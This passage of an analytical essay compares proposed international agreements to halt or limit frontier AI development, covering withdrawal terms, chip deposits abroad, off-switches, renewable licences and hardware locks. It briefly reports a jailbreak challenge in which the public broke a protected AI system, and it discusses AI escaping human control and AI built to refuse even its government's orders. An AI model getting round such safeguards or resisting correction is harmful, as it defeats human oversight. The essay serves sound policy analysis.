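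The draft allows a member to destroy chips only under supervision, and officials must then certify the destruction. Until they do, a broken chip counts as a working one, and nobody may salvage its parts without permission. This would stop a state from writing off chips it had hidden, or from stripping out the scarce memory before scrapping the rest.

### Why the draft keeps the chips

Scher and colleagues considered destroying existing chips and closing chip factories. They estimate that a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild the capacity to make superintelligence. They rejected the idea mainly because people would lose the use of existing AI systems, and because they think inspectors can track chips and check how they are used.

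One way to check that a data centre is not training a large model is to restrict the cables between its chips. With 2025 methods, training a model requires chips to exchange much more data than running one does, so a data centre with slow connections could serve customers but not train a large model.

Keeping the chips also gives states a reason to join. Members could buy AI chips and run large clusters under supervision, while the coalition would probably deny outsiders both the chips and the machines to make them.

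The drawback is a short breakout time. If a state expelled the inspectors from a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents and began a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about the size of the largest run in 2025, it would finish in about 58 days under the draft's assumptions about chip speed. With a million chips working equally efficiently, the run would take about six days.

To keep this danger from growing, the United States and China could together limit yearly chip production under the draft to replacements and modest expansion. Chip sales between members would normally go ahead, but sales of chipmaking machines would need both governments' consent. Scher and colleagues treat the machines more strictly because chips last only a few years, whereas a state could join, use the machines to build up a chip industry, and then leave with it.

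The decision to keep the chips running also depended on how capable AI was. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought it wasn't obvious that existing models could speed up the creation of superintelligence just by running. Models have become far more capable since. If a model can do dangerous research itself, inspectors have to check what it is working on, which is much harder than checking whether a data centre is training a new model. The draft requires members to switch off any chips whose use inspectors can't verify. Under a new agreement, that rule might apply to many more chips than its drafters expected.

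### Six stages from declarations to superintelligence

Scher and colleagues describe six stages through which states might reach the agreement and eventually move beyond it. They call this a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation.

| Stage | Main steps | What a member could undo |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Declarations | Leaders renounce some uses of AI, including first use of AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; each country starts tracking chips | Everything, at once |
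| 2. Communication | Secure channels, yearly confidential reports on important AI systems, notice of large training runs | The practice, but not what it has already disclosed |
| 3. Negotiation | Talks on binding limits; tests of ways to verify chip use | Nearly everything |
| 4. Full agreement | All the limits in the draft take effect | Most steps physically, but leaving lawfully costs it its chips |
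| 5. Preparation | Research on controlling superintelligence and on its social effects | The same as in stage four |
| 6. Superintelligence | Members build it with the safeguards they have developed | Possibly nothing |

By December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to parts of the first two stages, such as the incident channel, but not to yearly reports or notice of training runs.

The early stages resemble the practice bargains that Schelling recommended. The jump to stage four is difficult because members would accept limits on training, chips, factories and research more or less together. The theory of gradual exchange favours steps that get smaller, but here the largest step comes after three stages in which neither side has given up anything of great value. The two governments could make the jump smaller by first sealing a few data centres on each side, or by destroying some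 old chips as a trial.

*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version of the same proposal, advised against taking smaller steps first because its drafters thought the situation was already out of hand. MIRI has since said that it doesn't expect governments to go straight to the full agreement, and it presents the stages as one way they might reach it. Both views are reasonable, but delay would make the later stages harder. If chip sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, two years of preparation would leave inspectors tracking about six times as many new chips each year.

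### Twelve months' notice, and no chips afterwards

The MIRI draft has no end date. Like many arms control treaties, it lets a member withdraw if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The member must give 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

During those 12 months, the departing state must send all its covered chips and chipmaking equipment to a place that the Executive Council approves, or permanently disable them. The council's initial members are the United States and China, and the withdrawal article doesn't specify whether a departing member keeps its vote. After leaving, the state would face sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes if it tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues say they could not readily find a precedent for withdrawal terms this strict.

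The case for the rule is strong if a single breakout could be catastrophic. Without it, a state could remain a member while its rivals made no progress, then give notice and leave with its data centres ready to start, much as North Korea left the NPT with its reactor intact. Other members that expected this might leave too, or attack before the notice period ended. Under the draft, a state that left lawfully would pose little danger for years.

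But a state that wants its chips for a forbidden project has little reason to leave lawfully. Suppose it would gain 50 by leaving with its chips and lose 100 by leaving lawfully without them. If it instead expels the inspectors and keeps the chips, it faces a 30% chance of an attack in which it would lose 250, and otherwise gains the 50. On average it would lose 40, so it would stay unless it expected to lose more than that by staying, in which case it would break the agreement rather than give notice. If the chance of attack were below about 17%, it would break the agreement even if it lost nothing by staying.

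The surrender rule therefore depends on the threat behind it. That threat might be credible against a small country that imports its chips. It is much less credible against the United States or China, because bombing data centres in a nuclear-armed country could start a war the attacker was unwilling to risk. The rule would still have some value against these countries, since a government that kept its chips after leaving would clearly be in breach, and other governments could agree on sanctions more quickly.

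The same rule might keep states from joining. At the prices used earlier for new data centre capacity, replacing all American capacity as of the end of 2026 would cost about $390 billion to $775 billion. If a president signed, any successor who left the agreement would forfeit all of that capacity. This is the irreversibility paradox that Rodgers and Williams describe.

The rule also requires the most from a state when it is least willing to comply. Suppose the United States discovered a secret Chinese project and decided the agreement had failed. To leave lawfully, it would have to give up its chips in the year it most wanted them. An exception for a member whose rival cheated would help, but each side would probably accuse the other of cheating, as the United States and Russia did over the INF Treaty.

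A critic in an online discussion called the withdrawal terms underdeveloped. One of the draft's authors replied that the terms would need a lot of negotiation and that he had little confidence in the details. He still expected leaving to look unattractive, because a state outside the coalition would struggle to get chips and might face interference if it got them. This argument is more convincing for countries that import chips than for the two governments at the centre of the plan. The draft also mentions shared off-switches, renewable chip licences and data centres in third countries, which would rely less on a departing state's cooperation.

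A softer rule might deter fewer states from joining. It could require a departing member to switch off its chips under seal during the notice period and bar it from buying more. The member would have to disable the chips only if it refused continued inspection, so it would keep something of value for as long as it cooperated. Other members would get less protection, because the departing member could still break the seals.

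### Deciding when to resume

Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the limits. Researchers would need a years-long record of solving problems in alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), and experts would have to agree that their methods work for superintelligence. The conditions also include strong controls on misuse and a cautious development project under global monitoring. World leaders might add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power.

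These are subjects for negotiation more than tests that a government could pass. Some researchers who favour a slowdown have complained online that the draft lacks an exit plan and that its research ban would slow alignment work, leaving the world no closer to a safe restart after many years. Defenders reply that the governing body can relax the rules once researchers offer convincing evidence of safety, and that people who know more will be better able to set the standard.

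The draft does contain a procedure for lifting the halt. Its technical body can permit larger training runs for safety evaluations and other approved purposes, members hold a review conference every three years, and the council can amend the text. But amendments need American and Chinese agreement, so either government could prolong the halt indefinitely. The draft also doesn't say what evidence would be enough to lift the halt, as its critics say, though its defenders are probably right that nobody could specify this well today.

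Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looks for a way around this problem. He surveyed the exit terms of earlier weapons and environmental agreements and found that they mainly covered what happens when a state wants to leave early. None specified what achievement would end the treaty. He then compared possible conditions for relaxing a limit on AI training, and his ratings are below.

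| Condition | Does it track the real risk? | Can states verify it? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Developers prepare to race when it arrives |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Someone could cause an incident to prolong the limits |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Needs perhaps unprecedented cooperation |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Hard to define a sufficient test |

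Even a demanding test may mislead, as an example in Finke's paper shows. Paid testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system give harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. If an agreement had used the first trial as its condition for relaxing limits, states would have relaxed them too early.

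Finke recommends that the agreement last five years. An organisation set up at the start would use that time to propose conditions covering AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A member could also leave early, with four months' notice, if extraordinary events required it.

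Finke bases the notice period on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips to catch up and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a large data centre so far took around four months, so members could resume before the outsider was ready. He would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider could realistically catch up.

This design would probably be easier to sign than MIRI's, because each government would know that its sacrifice was limited. But it favours whichever member most wants to resume. That member could reject every proposed condition, refuse an extension and wait for the fifth year to end, whereas disagreement under the MIRI draft prolongs the halt.

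A known end date also encourages members to prepare for it. If yearly chip production grew 2.5-fold each year for five years, it would end up almost 100 times as large. If the computing needed to train a given model fell by a factor of three each year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP could achieve by the end of the fifth year what takes about 2.4 × 10²⁶ now. A fixed training limit would then allow more capable models each year, without any vote to relax it. A five-year agreement would therefore need limits on chip production and either restrictions on research or a training limit that fell each year.

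### A pause that begins with a failed audit

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes starting with oversight and pausing development only if that oversight finds a serious problem. Its Conditional AI Safety Treaty would set a computing threshold above which developers must submit to audits. Government AI safety institutes would test each model during its development, with access to its inner workings. If they judged the risk unacceptable, states would have to ensure that development paused.

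States would give up little at first, which is the main attraction. A government that doubts the danger could sign believing that its developers would pass the tests. Like the companies' if-then promises, the treaty would be hard to keep when a valuable model failed and the developer's own government had to stop it.

Another weakness is that by the time an institute finds a dangerous ability, the developer already has the weights, and others can't confirm that it has deleted every copy. Scher and colleagues therefore want to stop earlier, since nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

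Testing may also fail to show whether a model is safe or dangerous. Scholefield and colleagues say that institutes should be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but they describe a pause as following a finding that it does. When testing is inconclusive, it seems that development would stop under the first rule but continue under the second. The UK's institute has said that present tests can't certify a system as safe, so this could happen with many models. A treaty would need to state that development stops until the developer has convinced the institute that the risk is acceptable.

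| | MIRI draft | Finke | Scholefield and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| When limits on development begin | When the agreement takes effect | When the agreement takes effect | When an institute finds unacceptable risk |
| What ends them | American and Chinese consent | Agreed conditions or the end date | An institute's approval |
| If members disagree | The halt continues | The agreement ends | Unclear for models of uncertain risk |
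| How a member leaves | 12 months' notice, without its chips | 4 months' notice | No terms proposed |

The missing exit terms in the last column matter because, as Finke points out, the general law of treaties doesn't normally let a state withdraw from a treaty that has no withdrawal clause, unless the other members consent or the parties meant to allow it. Governments would probably insist on a withdrawal clause before signing.

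### Plan A: slow down first, pause later

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026, recommends another order. In its "Plan A", the American and Chinese governments intervene, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as an arms control deal in which the two countries jointly regulate the most advanced AI development.

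In the scenario, governments reach the deal in 2029. From 2030 to 2035 they let AI advance only to the level of top human experts, then pause until 2040 to improve its safety. Research on aligning and controlling AI continues throughout. The economy would still roughly double every year, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, which introduces an interview with the project's Daniel Kokotajlo.

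Growth on that scale would give members a strong reason to stay in the agreement, which a complete halt would not. More capable models could also help with safety research. Supporters of this approach doubt that a halt could last for decades, and one of them reports that such agreements often collapsed in war games.

The same introduction says that the plan keeps "the whole thing reversible", but one of its main concessions is permanent. Buteau writes in *AI 2040 is a governance plan, not a forecast* that the plan would make AI research transparent and let many companies and countries catch up to near the frontier. A leading country that shared its methods could not take them back if the deal failed. Sharing them would reassure rivals that it was not planning a sudden breakout, but more countries would then be able to attempt one.

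The late pause would also leave members much less time to respond to a violation than a pause that began before AI matched the best human researchers. By 2035 members would have such AI and far more chips to run it on, so a state that broke the agreement could put millions of copies to work on a successor at once.

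## Assets held as security: chips abroad, shared off-switches and renewable licences

A state would be less tempted to break an agreement if it immediately lost some of its chips for doing so. Under several proposals, a state would keep using its chips while it complied, but someone else could seize them or shut them down if it cheated. The state would give up less than if it destroyed the chips, and the arrangement would be harder to abandon than a pledge.

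### The older practice of giving hostages

Rulers once gave hostages as security for their treaties. Under the 1748 Treaty of Aix-la-Chapelle, Britain sent two noblemen to France as hostages until Britain returned the fortress of Louisbourg, in what is now Canada.

The economist Oliver Williamson analysed the commercial equivalent in *Credible Commitments* (1983). A supplier may hesitate to buy equipment that only one customer's orders would pay for. The customer can reassure the supplier by handing over something valuable as security, but the supplier may then invent a breach to keep it. The best security is therefore worth a lot to the customer but little to the supplier. In Williamson's example, a king who loves two daughters equally should send as a hostage the one his rival would be less tempted to keep.

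AI chips are poor hostages by this test, because almost any country would like more of them. If the holder could only shut the chips down, it couldn't take them for its own use, but a rival might still gain from the owner's loss. Much therefore depends on who can trigger that loss.

| Arrangement | Who could trigger the loss | Effect of a false alarm | What states must build first |
|---|---|---|---|
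| Chips hosted abroad | The host country | Lost access, which the host can restore unless it has destroyed the chips | Secure data centres in third countries |
| Off-switches | The rival | Permanent loss of the chips, or a temporary shutdown in a milder version | Switches that owners can't bypass and hackers can't reach |
| Renewable licences | Whoever signs the renewals | Chips stop until the signers renew | New chips with locks |
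| Rules built into hardware | The hardware itself, or states that withhold updates | Permitted work stops until states correct the rules | Tamper-resistant devices that rivals trust |

### Chips in a third country

Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could place many of its AI chips in a country over which it has little control and use them remotely. They meant this as security for a promise not to use AI to threaten other countries' survival, but it could also secure a limit on training.

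The owner would ship its chips to a neutral country and run permitted work on them remotely. Both rivals would inspect the site and control what entered and left. If the owner broke the agreement, the host country could cut the connection and seize or destroy the chips. *Verification for International AI Governance* suggests that rivals could gradually raise the share of their computing power held in neutral countries, each matching the other's increases.

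The host would have power over both sides. It might threaten a shutdown to win concessions, or give way to pressure from one of the rivals. Spreading the chips among several countries would limit any one host's power. In a crisis, the host could suspend access while it investigated, which makes mistakes easier to correct than they would be with a permanent off-switch.

Construction could start almost immediately, but some of the security problems have no publicly known robust solution. People with physical access to the machines might steal model weights or data. An owner would probably keep its most sensitive work at home and send routine work abroad.

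### How large the deposit must be

Suppose a state has 10 units of computing power, each worth 1 to it, and places x of them abroad. If cheating would gain it 4 and the host would certainly seize the deposit, x must be at least 4 to deter cheating. If the chance of seizure is 80%, the expected loss is 0.8x, so x must be at least 5.

Now suppose the gain from cheating starts at 2 and doubles every year as AI improves, while the state keeps 5 units abroad.

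| Time | Gain from cheating | Deposit needed | Is a deposit of 5 enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 2 | 2.5 | Yes |
| After one year | 4 | 5 | Only just |
| After two years | 8 | 10 | No |
| After three years | 16 | 20 | No, and the state has only 10 units |

Patell and Guest derive the same condition from a formal model, and they warn that an amount that looks very large today could be trivial to a country with powerful AI.

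They suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or choosing things that AI would not make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. A government seems unlikely to give up decisive power to recover artefacts. Increasing the deposit is more promising, but the state eventually runs out of chips to add, especially if the agreement also limits chip production.

A state also can't use chips held abroad for secret work at home, but this helps only if cheating takes most of its computing power. The American stock is about 31 million H100-equivalents, so each of the 10 units would contain about 3 million. That is 30 times the 100,000 assumed earlier to be enough for one forbidden training run, so the United States could cheat even with nine units abroad.

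### When the owner gets it back

If the agreement fixed a date for returning the deposit, a state could wait until then and cheat afterwards. Patell and Guest offer two partial answers. The chips could stay abroad indefinitely, since the owner can use them there. Alternatively, the host could return the deposit a set time after the owner's AI reached an agreed level, which would give rivals a period of relative safety to negotiate or catch up.

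A state with powerful AI might also take the deposit back by force. The host could destroy the chips as soon as it saw an attack on the rival, so the attacker would have to strike the host and the rival at once. This safeguard works only if the host notices the attack in time and is willing to anger a much stronger country.

### Off-switches in each other's data centres

Scher and colleagues mention that American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's chip clusters that would let either country permanently shut down the other's. They left this idea, multiparty licences and hosting abroad out of the agreement's terms because they wanted to keep to "minimal deterrence methods".

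The two countries would not be equally exposed, because the American stock of chips is more than ten times as large as China's. They could instead fit switches to equal amounts, but the switches would then cover less than a tenth of the American stock.

If both switches work, each side can retaliate, which gives both a reason to hold back. But if one country has secretly bypassed the switches on its own territory, it can shut down its rival's chips in a crisis and keep its own running. Hackers who gained control of a switch could do the same damage. Inspectors would therefore need to test the switches regularly without setting them off.

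A permanent shutdown also leaves no way to correct a mistake. A switch that cut the power for a month would give the governments time to investigate, though it would be a weaker deterrent.

Patell and Guest describe an automatic version, in which a system would cut the power to important military data centres if it detected that their owner had launched a first strike. No government would have to decide on the punishment, so a guilty state could be more certain of it. But an adversary might fake evidence of an attack. A pause for review, like the Security Council's 30 days under the Iran deal, would reduce that danger, though a powerful state might use it to escape punishment. Patell and Guest call these mechanisms speculative and think it very unlikely that the United States would accept them today.

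### Chips that need permission to keep running

Under a renewable licence, the chips stop unless several parties agree to keep them running, so a state that left the agreement could no longer use them once its current licence ran out. A licence would also eventually stop the chips if communications failed, whereas an off-switch would leave them running.

A licence can stop a forbidden training run only if it expires before the run finishes. In the earlier breakout example, the run took 58 days with 100,000 H100-equivalents and about six days with a million. A state that expelled the inspectors just after renewing a 90-day licence could finish either run. A 30-day licence would stop the slower run but not the faster one. A five-day licence would stop both, but a breakdown of more than five days in the licensing system would shut down every data centre that had kept the rules.

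*Verification for International AI Governance* compares three ways of issuing licences. If the chips' owner issues them while its rival watches, the rival gets a warning, but the owner can still leave the agreement with working chips. If the rival issues them, the owner loses much more by leaving, but the rival could also refuse a renewal during an unrelated dispute. Two countries could each accept this risk from the other, as nuclear powers accept that each can destroy the other.

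The third option is to divide the power among several parties by giving each a cryptographic key. If there are five keys and a renewal needs all of them, any holder can block it, and an attack that destroyed one key would prevent all future renewals. If three of the five are enough, and the owner has two, its rival two and a neutral country one, the neutral country has the deciding vote, and both sides would pressure it in a crisis.

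Licences could also deal with missing chips. A state might report chips as lost while moving them to a hidden data centre. If the other parties refused to renew the licences for those chips, the state would gain little from hiding them.

The main obstacle is that manufacturers would have to build the locks into new chips, which would take at least a few years. If chip sales kept growing at the present rate, locked chips would make up most of the stock two years after factories began producing them. If the agreement limited production, replacing the old chips would take longer, and states might need to seal the old ones in the meantime.

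### Hardware that enforces agreed rules

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a more ambitious lock, a small security processor sealed with the AI chip in a tamper-resistant case. The processor would check the chip's work against rules that states had agreed on. For example, it might block a training run above a set size unless the model had passed certain safety tests.

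Each update would need the signatures of all the approving states, so no state could change the rules alone. Updates would expire after a set period, perhaps three months, and chips without a valid one would stop working or allow only small computations. A state could still leave the agreement by manufacturing unrestricted chips, but that would take time and give others a chance to react.

With an expiry date, one state could refuse to sign the next update until it got something in return. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let a majority extend the existing rules. If one signature were enough, a state could agree to stricter rules and then secretly extend the old ones for its own chips. With only three approving states, however, any two would form a majority and could demand concessions from the third.

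The most dangerous failure would be for one state to find a way to unlock its own chips and then refuse to sign the update that fixed the flaw, leaving its rivals bound by limits it no longer followed. Under an agreement that relied on monitoring alone, by contrast, the rivals could abandon the limits as soon as they discovered the breach.

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to show why this matters. Suppose a government values keeping the agreement at 1, winning an AI race at 1.5, and either losing the race or suffering a catastrophe at 0. Suppose also that a race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. If being the first to break the agreement gives the government a 50% chance of winning when there is no catastrophe, cheating is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 0.68, so it keeps the agreement. If a secret way round the locks raises that chance to 80%, cheating is worth 1.08 and the agreement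 fails. Cheating becomes the better option once the chance of winning exceeds about 74%.

The model probably makes agreements look a little too stable, because most governments would rather lose a race than suffer a catastrophe. It still supports Aarne and Petrie's view that monitoring alone would often be more stable than enforced rules. Enforced rules would have the advantage if a state could do decisive harm within hours of breaking the agreement, but Aarne and Petrie did not find that very plausible in 2025.

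Rivals would also have to trust the hardware. They could design it together or use two security processors, one from each side, that would lock the device if their results differed. Inspectors would test samples from the factory. If they examined one device in every 1,000, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one compromised device if there were 1,000 of them, and a 95% chance if there were 3,000.

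Some of the parts exist, including commercial security processors and Nvidia chips that can keep data secret while processing it. The complete system remains a proposal, and in February 2026 Patell and Guest cited an estimate that the technology might need "several years" of development. Writing the rules may be harder than building the device, because a chip often can't determine whether someone will use its results to do harm.

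### Removing the option altogether

A deposit stops deterring cheating once cheating becomes valuable enough. Foreclosure guarantees would avoid this problem by making a state unable to do what others fear. Patell and Guest describe two kinds for AI. A country could build only systems that lack certain abilities, such as designing decisive new weapons. Or its systems could have those abilities but reliably refuse to use them, even if the government ordered them to.

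Developers can't yet make refusals that reliable. Even if they could, a rival would have to confirm that every system it knew about had the promised limits, that nobody had altered one since the last inspection, and that there were no secret systems. Confirming the last of these might require tracking much of the country's computing power.

AI that seems harmless could still contribute to ordinary research that leads to a new weapon. It could also help build a successor without the limits, so every generation of AI would have to refuse to do this. Patell and Guest warn that such refusals could prevent developers from correcting a dangerous mistake, and that others could use the same technique to make bad principles permanent.

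Restrictions on particular weapons might be easier to achieve. Patell and Guest discuss weapons that could fire only in response to an attack, although both the owner and its enemies would have reasons to make the sensors give false readings. A missile that disabled itself on entering a rival's airspace would need to track only its own position. The rival would still have to be sure that nobody could remove the restriction and that the owner had no unrestricted missiles elsewhere.
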